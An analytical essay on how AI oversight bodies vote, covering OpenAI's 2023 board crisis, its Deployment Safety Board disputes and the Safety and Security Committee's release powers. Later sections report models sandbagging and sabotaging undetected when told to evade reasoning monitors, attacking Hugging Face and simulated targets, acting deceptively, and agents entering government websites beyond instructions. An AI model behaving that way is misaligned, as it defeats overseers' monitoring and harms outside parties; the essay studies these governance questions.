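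Defenders of boards reply that directors and management settle their disagreements before the vote. The requests for information in the Israeli minutes partly support this, since a director who sends a proposal back has influenced it without voting against it. But management offered only one option on 99 per cent of issues, and that option could equally have been a compromise with the directors or what management wanted from the start.

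Courts differ from boards mainly in how cases reach them. The Supreme Court agrees to hear fewer than 1 per cent of the petitions it receives. Litigants also filter cases before any court sees them. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the two sides tend to settle when the result is obvious, so mostly doubtful cases go to judgment. Stiglitz found some support for this in his model's forecasts, many of which put the chance of reversal a little above even and few of which showed a certain loss. A company, by contrast, has every reason to bring its own board mainly proposals it expects to pass.

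### Forecasting an AI oversight body

Forecasts of votes on AI oversight bodies should also be compared with a base rate. If a safety committee has approved nineteen of twenty releases, a forecaster should be judged on whether they can identify in advance the one it did not approve. The 2002 contest also suggests that an outsider with limited time should try to judge the members near the middle, because the votes of the most cautious and most permissive members are easy to guess and seldom change the result.

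The statistical methods transfer badly to AI committees, mainly because these committees make so few decisions. Suppose a committee approves 70 per cent of what it considers, and an expert can predict its decisions with 85 per cent accuracy. Over ten decisions, someone who always predicts approval has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least eight right. The expert has an 18 per cent chance of getting seven or fewer right, so it could take years to tell the two apart.

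Short tenures further reduce the number of past votes a model can use. Ruger and colleagues designed their model for a court whose membership had been stable for years. When Stiglitz reran it using only the two earlier terms in which the present nine justices had sat together, it got 70 per cent of outcomes right, three points below guessing the same outcome every time. Two terms contain more than a hundred cases with named votes, more than most AI oversight bodies will produce before several of their members leave.

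AI bodies also face questions with no close precedent. Stiglitz warns that forecasts are least stable in areas where the Supreme Court rarely hears cases, such as Indian law. Nearly every important question for a committee on AI is similarly unfamiliar. The board that removed OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 had no series of similar votes to extrapolate from. On courts and bodies such as the US Federal Trade Commission, party is a useful substitute for a long voting record. Members of a company's committee have no party label, so outsiders have to infer their views from their careers, their public statements and who appointed them.

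Finally, AI oversight bodies usually keep their votes secret, though they have some choice about this. Stiglitz points out that courts control the information that forecasts depend on. The federal appeals court in Washington began announcing its panels earlier, which makes its rulings easier to predict. The European Court of Justice issues a single judgment and publishes no dissents. With most AI oversight bodies, an outsider may likewise learn that a committee approved a release, but not whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2.

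## OpenAI's board in November 2023

The vote on OpenAI's chief executive is an exception to this secrecy. On 16 November 2023, four of the company's six directors removed Sam Altman. He was back within a week, by which time three of the four had left the board. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had broken with OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath, and most of their evidence became public in 2026.

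The directors were deciding whether Altman had been candid enough with them to keep his job. They were not voting on a model release, so we cannot infer from the vote whether they would have stopped a risky one. However, their reasons included disputes about safety reviews, and those disputes are a good example of how a check can fail before anyone votes.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit corporation that controlled a for-profit company. Its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors, who had no seats on it. Microsoft, the largest investor, also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models.

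### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. The investor Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer. OpenAI did not replace them, so six members remained in November: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher.

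If removing the chief executive takes a majority of the directors in office, the departures had this effect:

| Directors in office | Majority | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner together |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | five | one vote short |
| Eight, after the first departure | five | one vote short |
| Seven, after the second | four | enough |
| Six, after Hurd left | four | enough |

The empty seats made it easier to remove Altman because the quota fell along with the number of directors. With a fixed quota, they would have made it harder. After the two departures in March, four directors were a majority. Hurd's departure left the quota at four but removed a possible spare vote for either side.

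Under the slightly different default in Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can pass a motion unless the company's own rules require more. Three directors could therefore have passed the motion if only the four had attended. But Altman and Brockman would presumably have attended any meeting they knew about and voted no, and with all six present the motion would again have needed four votes.

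*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces parts of Sutskever's sworn evidence of 1 October 2025, in which a lawyer asked what change in the board he had been waiting for. He answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this change came with a series of rapid departures, though he could not remember who had left. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but would not call this planning, because it had not been feasible before the board changed.

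If he never counted D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner as obvious friends of Altman, his answer implies that a friendly majority of the original nine included Altman, Brockman and the three directors who left, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. He may have misjudged at least one of them. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling it. Nobody knows how she would have voted in November 2023.

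The seats stayed empty partly because the directors could not agree on how to fill them. According to Toner's deposition, quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, the board had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet and contributed significantly to the deadlock.

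If she is right, the delay did Altman serious harm. Two new directors loyal to him would have raised the board to eight and the quota to five, so the four could not have removed him. One would not have been enough, since four is still a majority of seven. One safety researcher who shared the critics' doubts would have given them five votes out of seven, so no single member of the group would have been pivotal.

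Two attempts to change the board's membership had also failed. In April 2023 Altman told the directors that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, since D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that the board had already agreed to treat only companies training their own advanced models as conflicts, and Quora trained none. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise the company more actively.

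The second attempt concerned Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, a rival. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point told Altman he would support her removal. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the six votes. According to McCauley, Altman then told Sutskever that she too thought Toner should obviously go, which would have made four. McCauley denied having said so, and the directors came to see the episode as one of their main grievances.

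Removing either critic would have done Altman little good unless he also filled the seat with an ally. If one of the four directors who voted to remove him had already left, the other three would still have been a majority of the five-member board. An ally in the empty seat would have made the vote a 3–3 tie, and Altman would have stayed.

### Four pivotal votes and one swing vote

Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all signed the document that ended Altman's employment on 16 November. Removing him required four votes. If any one of them had refused, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job. Each of the four was therefore pivotal, and the vote count gives no reason to single out Sutskever.

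People call Sutskever the swing vote for other reasons. He was the only OpenAI employee among the four and had founded the company with Altman and Brockman, so an outsider would have expected him to side with them. He also changed his mind four days later. Both facts make his vote more surprising than the others, but they don't make it more decisive.

Sutskever seems to have been the first director to decide that Altman should be removed, although a swing voter is usually thought of as the last to decide. By his own account he had been considering the removal since at least the autumn of 2022, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports similar testimony from him at the trial. Toner told the court that the directors' decision began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and in Fortune (2026) she attributes it to "a pattern of behavior"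 rather than a single incident. If the pivotal vote is the last to become available, it belonged to D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner.

However, the three outside directors did not simply follow Sutskever. After those first conversations, one or all of them asked him for supporting evidence. In his deposition, he said the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo, which on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He later said he had thought the appropriate action was "termination". He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He also wrote a second memo criticising Brockman.

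Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had no seat on the board. She also told Sutskever that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. She had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, so it had passed through at least two people before it reached the directors. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap, nor did he check Murati's claim that an earlier employer had in effect fired Brockman. He said that he had "fully believed" her and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the colleagues the memo named as witnesses.

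The four signatures were weaker evidence if all four directors were relying on Murati. McCauley's deposition suggests that they had other grounds, because in it she confirmed six incidents that had counted against Altman. The directors had direct knowledge of at least three of them: the arguments over new members, their own surprise at ChatGPT's release, and a remark attributed to McCauley that she said she had never made. She said they had seen screenshots relating to another incident, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's material therefore added to a case the directors already had, which fits Toner's testimony that Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's concerns.

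Murati's own account is more reserved. She stood by her criticisms but called them "completely management related", and she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. In a September 2022 document, apparently shared with Altman, she had complained that constant panic about projects and goals was creating chaos. She could complain to Altman, or about him, without wanting him fired, and the directors may have mistaken her evidence for a promise of support. They named her interim chief executive in the same document that dismissed Altman.

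### The Deployment Safety Board

Three of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed involved another small body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up jointly to review models before release. Toner did not think highly of the DSB's methods, which she said became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But the directors' complaint concerned what Altman had told them and his colleagues about the DSB's reviews.

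The first dispute dates from the winter of 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the directors the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one. In the second dispute, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

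The third concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* reports that, in testimony shown at the trial, Murati said Altman had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go to the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether that was true, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the department, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

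All three disputes are about agenda control, meaning what reached the DSB and what the directors heard about its work. A rule that every release needs the DSB's approval gives no protection if a company can run a test without asking or an executive can declare a model exempt. The DSB's members had no chance to object to the test in India, however cautious they were and whatever their quota. The DSB had done some work on the three additions, but the directors heard the wrong result. A board that believes a safety committee has approved a feature has little reason to look into the feature itself.

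The evidence for the three disputes is uneven. Murati spoke about GPT-4 Turbo from her own knowledge, but Sutskever, who had included the episode in his memo, had no firsthand knowledge of it. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he said he did not know whether the model had eventually gone through the DSB, and had only thought he knew whether Altman supported a review. He had never asked Kwon, and he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Microsoft ran the test in India, so the charge against Altman in that dispute is that he kept quiet about it.

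In the Turbo episode, Altman may have innocently misunderstood or loosely summarised what the lawyers had told him. Murati called it a "misalignment" between the two men. An innocent mistake is less plausible for the three additions, because he reported three approvals when there had been one, and so short a list is hard to get that wrong. Both statements were about a safety review, both were wrong according to the people who checked, and both made review look less necessary.

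Altman and his defenders answer some of the other charges more directly. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Altman said that he made no money from the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund that the directors were surprised to find he owned. Field and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that, according to Toner's testimony, neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to respond before the vote, and the directors did not look at their personnel files.

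### Five days in November

The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November, a day after the four had signed. Its main stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with the directors. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The four had also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

OpenAI's executives soon told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine agreeing in some extreme circumstances, but not in this case.

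Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and recalled that the others were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has disputed his account, and said at the trial that she had thought a merger was worth considering among a set of difficult options. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The four directors had voted unanimously, but they already disagreed about what should happen next.

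On Sunday 19 November the board said it stood firmly by its decision. Murati was now working for Altman's return, and the two exchanged 78 text messages in the 14 hours from early Sunday evening. D'Angelo was trying to find a new set of directors that everyone could accept. Altman wrote that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that his proposal would not work. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Murati told Altman that the directors were convinced of their decision and did not care if everyone quit.

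By Monday 20 November Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. Nadella later testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor. The offer meant that staff risked little by resigning, because they could leave together for a company that already had the computers they needed. In an open letter they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) puts the number of signatures at over 700, from a staff of about 770, and Field puts it at more than 750.

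Sutskever signed too. He said in his deposition that he had withdrawn his support for the firing because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." Text messages among the trial exhibits suggest that he had vested shares worth about $4 billion at the time, but he denied having worried about losing them. Early on Monday morning, Murati told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning, and said she was confident of this because Sutskever had signed.

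She was right about the outcome, but Sutskever's change of side could not have produced it by votes alone. Altman and Brockman were no longer directors, so the board had four members and a majority was three. On Monday Sutskever was one against three and needed two of the others to agree with him. If only one had, the board would have split 2–2, and Altman would have stayed out because he had already been removed. On Thursday, before the removal, Sutskever could have saved Altman's job by withholding his own vote.

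They agreed later that week, and Altman returned as chief executive five days after the announcement. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed on, and two new directors joined him on a three-person board: Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

No court or shareholder overruled the board. It had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it, and the same directors then agreed to reverse the decision. They lacked effective power, because the dismissal could hold only if several hundred employees kept coming to work and Microsoft kept treating the board as the company's owner. Practising lawyers writing in LegalTech News made the same distinction. They also doubted that the law would let directors put the interests of humanity so far ahead of those of employees and investors that the company itself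 collapsed.

The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the letter changed the fallback. The alternative to Altman went from OpenAI under somebody else on Thursday to an almost empty company by Monday. A director who thought an almost empty company was worse than Altman's return had a reason to give in.

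Some observers think the board could have held out. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI* that the firing would have succeeded if the directors, Sutskever and Murati had explained their reasons from the start. Toner's evidence partly supports this. She said that Murati showed no interest in telling her own team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered, and waited to see how events would turn out, not realising that "she was the wind." Murati replies that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and never got one she could trust. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back.

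Both women may be describing the same gap, since the directors needed Murati to make their decision legitimate, while she wanted them to do that before she would defend it. A fuller explanation would have done the board little harm and might have kept some of the staff neutral. It would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's offer, so I would not go as far as thezvi does.

### The settlement and the WilmerHale review

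The directors who resigned got some concessions in return. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, D'Angelo kept his, and the new board promised an independent review. But Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis, and McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about him. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her into resigning (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

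Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale for the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not anticipated the upheaval. Altman then rejoined the board.

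The sworn evidence supports much of this. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Toner said in December 2023 that the issue was trust. But the summary did not explain what had destroyed the trust, and gave no finding on the three disputes about the DSB. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in the same live blog. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but said he was too removed to judge the investigation.

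The trial also did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors, because the jurors did not have to decide that question. They rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but those claims concerned OpenAI's move away from its charitable structure.

### What an outsider could have foreseen

An outsider could have worked out from the list of directors in October 2023 that Altman was vulnerable. He and Brockman would vote against his removal, so it required the votes of all four other directors, including Sutskever. That made Sutskever worth watching, but it did not make a firing likely. If an outsider had given each of the four a 30 per cent chance of voting to remove Altman, independently of the rest, the chance that all four would do so was 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. The base rate was also low, since boards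 seldom oppose their chief executives on anything.

The four directors talked to each other and read the same memo, so their decisions were not independent. If that evidence raised each director's probability to 90 per cent, the chance of four votes rose to 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on whether such evidence existed and had reached the directors, which an outsider could not know. For instance, Toner's account of learning about ChatGPT from Twitter became public only in May 2024, when *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported it. Even Altman, who had a seat on the board, apparently did not see the vote coming.

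The directors' reputations would have misled a forecaster about why the board fired Altman. Toner had worked with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, and OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Open Philanthropy's links to people at Anthropic. Someone who ranked the directors from cautious to permissive might well have picked the four who voted to fire Altman, but would have expected them to do it over a dangerous release. Sutskever's memo was mostly about Altman's management, and he had recently been willing to remove Toner. Supreme Court forecasters make a similar mistake when they expect a familiar ideological split in a case that depends on something else.

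The reversal was easier to foresee than the vote. The public knew that the board depended on Microsoft and that no director represented the investors, and the press had reported the planned share sale. An outsider could have used these facts to predict strong resistance, but hardly a letter from more than 90% of the staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". The directors also misjudged Murati, even though they had spoken to her at length and chosen her to run the company, so an outsider is unlikely to have judged her better.

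## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which began as an advisory group that included Altman and several of his employees. The committee can now halt a release, and in October 2025 two state attorneys general made that power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure its business. It meets in private, so outsiders must reconstruct its record from company announcements, legal agreements and an interview with its chair.

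### From ten members to four, and then five

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024 and named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Altman and people who worked for him then held six of the ten places. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman was helping to review his own company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so even a majority of its members could not have stopped a release.

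The board reorganized the committee in September 2024. Altman, Taylor and the employees left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), management would brief the committee on major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

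The committee had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Paul Christiano announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining as the fifth. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI's 2023 board had considered him for a seat while it was deadlocked over new directors.

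| Date | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman, five employees | Recommendations to the board |
| June 2024 | The same nine and Nakasone | Recommendations to the board |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Delaying releases, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | Four members | An "effective approval right" and the power to halt releases |
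| September 2026 | Probably the same four and Christiano | The same |

The SSC therefore probably has five members today. When the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced Christiano's appointment, it named only him and Kolter as members and did not give the committee's size. The count of five depends on D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all having stayed.

The announcement also says in a footnote that Christiano, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He holds that title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced AI models, so the recusal applies to his government work, not to his work on the committee. If it also covered the committee, he would have joined without being able to vote on any OpenAI model.

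### The California and Delaware conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI covers the SSC in the most detail.

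It requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in keeping with the committee's practice before the restructuring. An approval right normally means that the company can't act until the committee agrees. The word "effective" could allow something weaker, such as a habit of consulting the committee and not releasing a model over its objection. The reference to earlier practice doesn't settle which meaning applies, because that practice took place in private.

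The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Management therefore can't overcome an objection by showing that the model passed its tests. The memorandum doesn't give the committee the power to release a model that the thresholds would block.

The committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases, but some of the most serious risks arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of these models had never been released. Halting a release therefore could not have prevented that model's part in the attack. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and can require safeguards during development, but the memorandum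 does not mention halting a training run.

The chair of the SSC must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. Kolter, the chair, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, but he has no vote on the board. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, along with any further information they get about safety. These rights limit management's control over the committee's agenda, since Kolter can learn of a planned release without waiting for management to bring it to the committee.

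On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders. The same restriction covers everything SSC members decide in that role. It does not define which questions count as safety questions. Whether a director could weigh profits in setting a launch date would therefore depend on whether that director thought of it as a commercial matter or a safety matter.

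The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are nearly the same as those in California's memorandum, and they describe the SSC as "a critical decision maker" on safety. Neither state can veto a release. The Foundation can change the SSC's authority if it notifies California in advance. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice for some other decisions, such as changing the company's mission, but doesn't specify a notice period for this one. California can take disputes over the memorandum to court, and both parties must agree to end it.

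Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) was signed by four people who had campaigned against the restructuring, including a former OpenAI employee. It nevertheless called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no oversight of the company. It welcomed the SSC's approval right as the most important change, but complained that the right's scope was either poorly defined or set out in documents OpenAI had not published.

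### The missing voting rules

Neither state's published conditions specify the committee's quota, quorum or rule for ties, or whether the chair has a casting vote. The California memorandum instead refers to a written consent that OpenAI's board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before it announced the new committee. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to publish that document. The company's certificate of incorporation is public and contains the duty to consider only the mission, but the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, so its voting rules are more likely to be in the Foundation's documents.

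If those documents don't set a voting rule, Delaware's default for boards applies to the committee too, so a majority of the members present decides. With four members present, a motion needs three votes, so a 2–2 split defeats it.

Such a split blocks a release if the "effective approval right" amounts to an approval rule, but not if it amounts to a halting rule. Evidence from before the restructuring favours the halting rule. In 2024, OpenAI described the committee's authority as the power to delay a release. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds weaker than that. Since California's approval right is supposed to match that earlier practice, the use of the word "approval" may have changed little.

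The SSC had four members for two years, and the choice between a halting rule and an approval rule matters most for committees of that kind. In the earlier four-member example, the release stops 18 per cent of the time under a halting rule and 52 per cent under an approval rule. A fifth member closes the gap only when all five take part, because the other four can tie if one is ill or recused.

There may also be no vote. Management could brief the SSC, hear no objection and go ahead. That would amount to a halting rule, with the added obstacle that somebody has to propose a halt. The committee could remove this uncertainty by recording a vote on every major release.

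### From the advisory group to the committee

Before a release reaches the SSC, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses evidence about the model's risks under the Preparedness Framework, the company policy that sets the risk thresholds. Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems* describes the original design, in which the group sends its recommendations to management and the board simultaneously, and the board can override management's decision. Sending the recommendations to both at once makes it harder for management to filter bad news. This would have been a useful safeguard in 2023, when Altman told the directors that a different safety board had approved features it had not approved.

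Management is a veto player because no model is released without its decision. The advisory group is not one, because management can reject its advice. The SSC is a veto player if its objections are binding. The Foundation's full board is above the SSC, shares oversight of releases, and can change the committee's powers.

The SSC can act only on models that management wants to release. Its visible record therefore omits every model that management withholds on its own before the committee can act, including any withheld because management expects the committee to object.

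The SSC may have more influence over the criteria for launching models than over any single release. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would approve a new framework with clearly defined launch criteria. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. If the committee must approve the new version, it can set conditions for many future models at once, before OpenAI has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

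Few of the SSC's decisions are publicly known. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model the company was then releasing. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has since been more open about delays, especially those of two models in September 2026, but not about the committee's part in them.

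### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI told Axios on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

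On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. A model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In one test on twenty recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used browser component, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

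OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nevertheless announced that the model would be available soon, because the company believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

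Whether the safeguards were sufficient was a judgement, and the evidence did not all favour release:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden hacking requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to attack the test's own infrastructure on very hard tasks | 56% of tests | none |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | baseline | about half as many |
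| Ease of monitoring the model's reasoning | baseline | worse |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. When testers told Astra to evade this monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI replied that the model was following instructions and that it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But evidence that a model behaves well is weaker if the model can hide misbehaviour. Reasonable committee members could have voted differently on the same results.

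The UK's AI Security Institute later reported, on 28 September, that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI's reasons for the release are clearer than who approved it. In its two posts, OpenAI writes about what "we" believe and does not say whether the SSC, the advisory group or an executive made the final decision. The SSC evidently did not stop the release, but the posts do not show whether it voted in favor, raised no objection or negotiated the terms.

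The limits on Astra's hacking abilities are the sort of compromise that management would offer a doubtful committee in the take-it-or-leave-it model. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to limit access, because it had just been responsible for an attack on another company and was selling its models as tools for defence. Only the earlier drafts of the release plan could show whether the SSC made a difference.

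If the SSC did vote, its four earlier members would have decided the matter, because Christiano announced his appointment six days after the release. If they had split 2–2, the outcome would have depended on the committee's rule for ties, which is unpublished.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It persisted longer with its tasks than earlier models, which is useful but can lead it to do things its users have not authorised. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception. The Associated Press called the decision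 a delay, while Jackson called it a cancellation. The difference is partly one of wording, since OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same underlying model.

On the available evidence, OpenAI's staff and management deserve the credit for this decision. The Associated Press attributed it to concerns raised by the company's researchers, and Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral". Neither mentions the SSC. The committee may have known about the decision, and Kolter was entitled to the information that the company's directors received. But once management had decided to hold the model back, there was no release for the committee to halt.

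Events outside the committee are enough to explain the decision. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. Altman was also publicly calling for a slower pace of development. Management may also have expected a stricter committee to object, since Christiano had joined 19 days before the decision.

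Holding the model back was also commercially costly. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company that withholds a product under those conditions is taking some account of safety. Jackson objects that a private company should not make this choice at all, because competitors may be less careful and OpenAI itself may be less careful next time. The SSC only partly answers this objection, because although it is separate from management, the same organisation appoints its members, supplies most of their information and keeps their votes confidential. A regulator whose approval every company needed would be a veto player outside all of them.

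### Where Christiano might stand

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, figures he called subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps developers could take.

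These views suggest that Christiano is nearer the cautious end of the committee than the middle. If he is more cautious than all four earlier members, his effect depends on the committee's voting rule, which OpenAI has not published. Under an approval rule, the four-member committee needed three votes to release a model, so its second most cautious member was decisive. With Christiano added, a release still needs three votes and he is not expected to provide one, so the same member remains decisive. Under a halting rule, the four-member committee needed three votes to stop a release, so its second most permissive member was decisive. With Christiano voting to stop, only two of the original four need to join him, and the decisive member becomes the second most cautious of those four.

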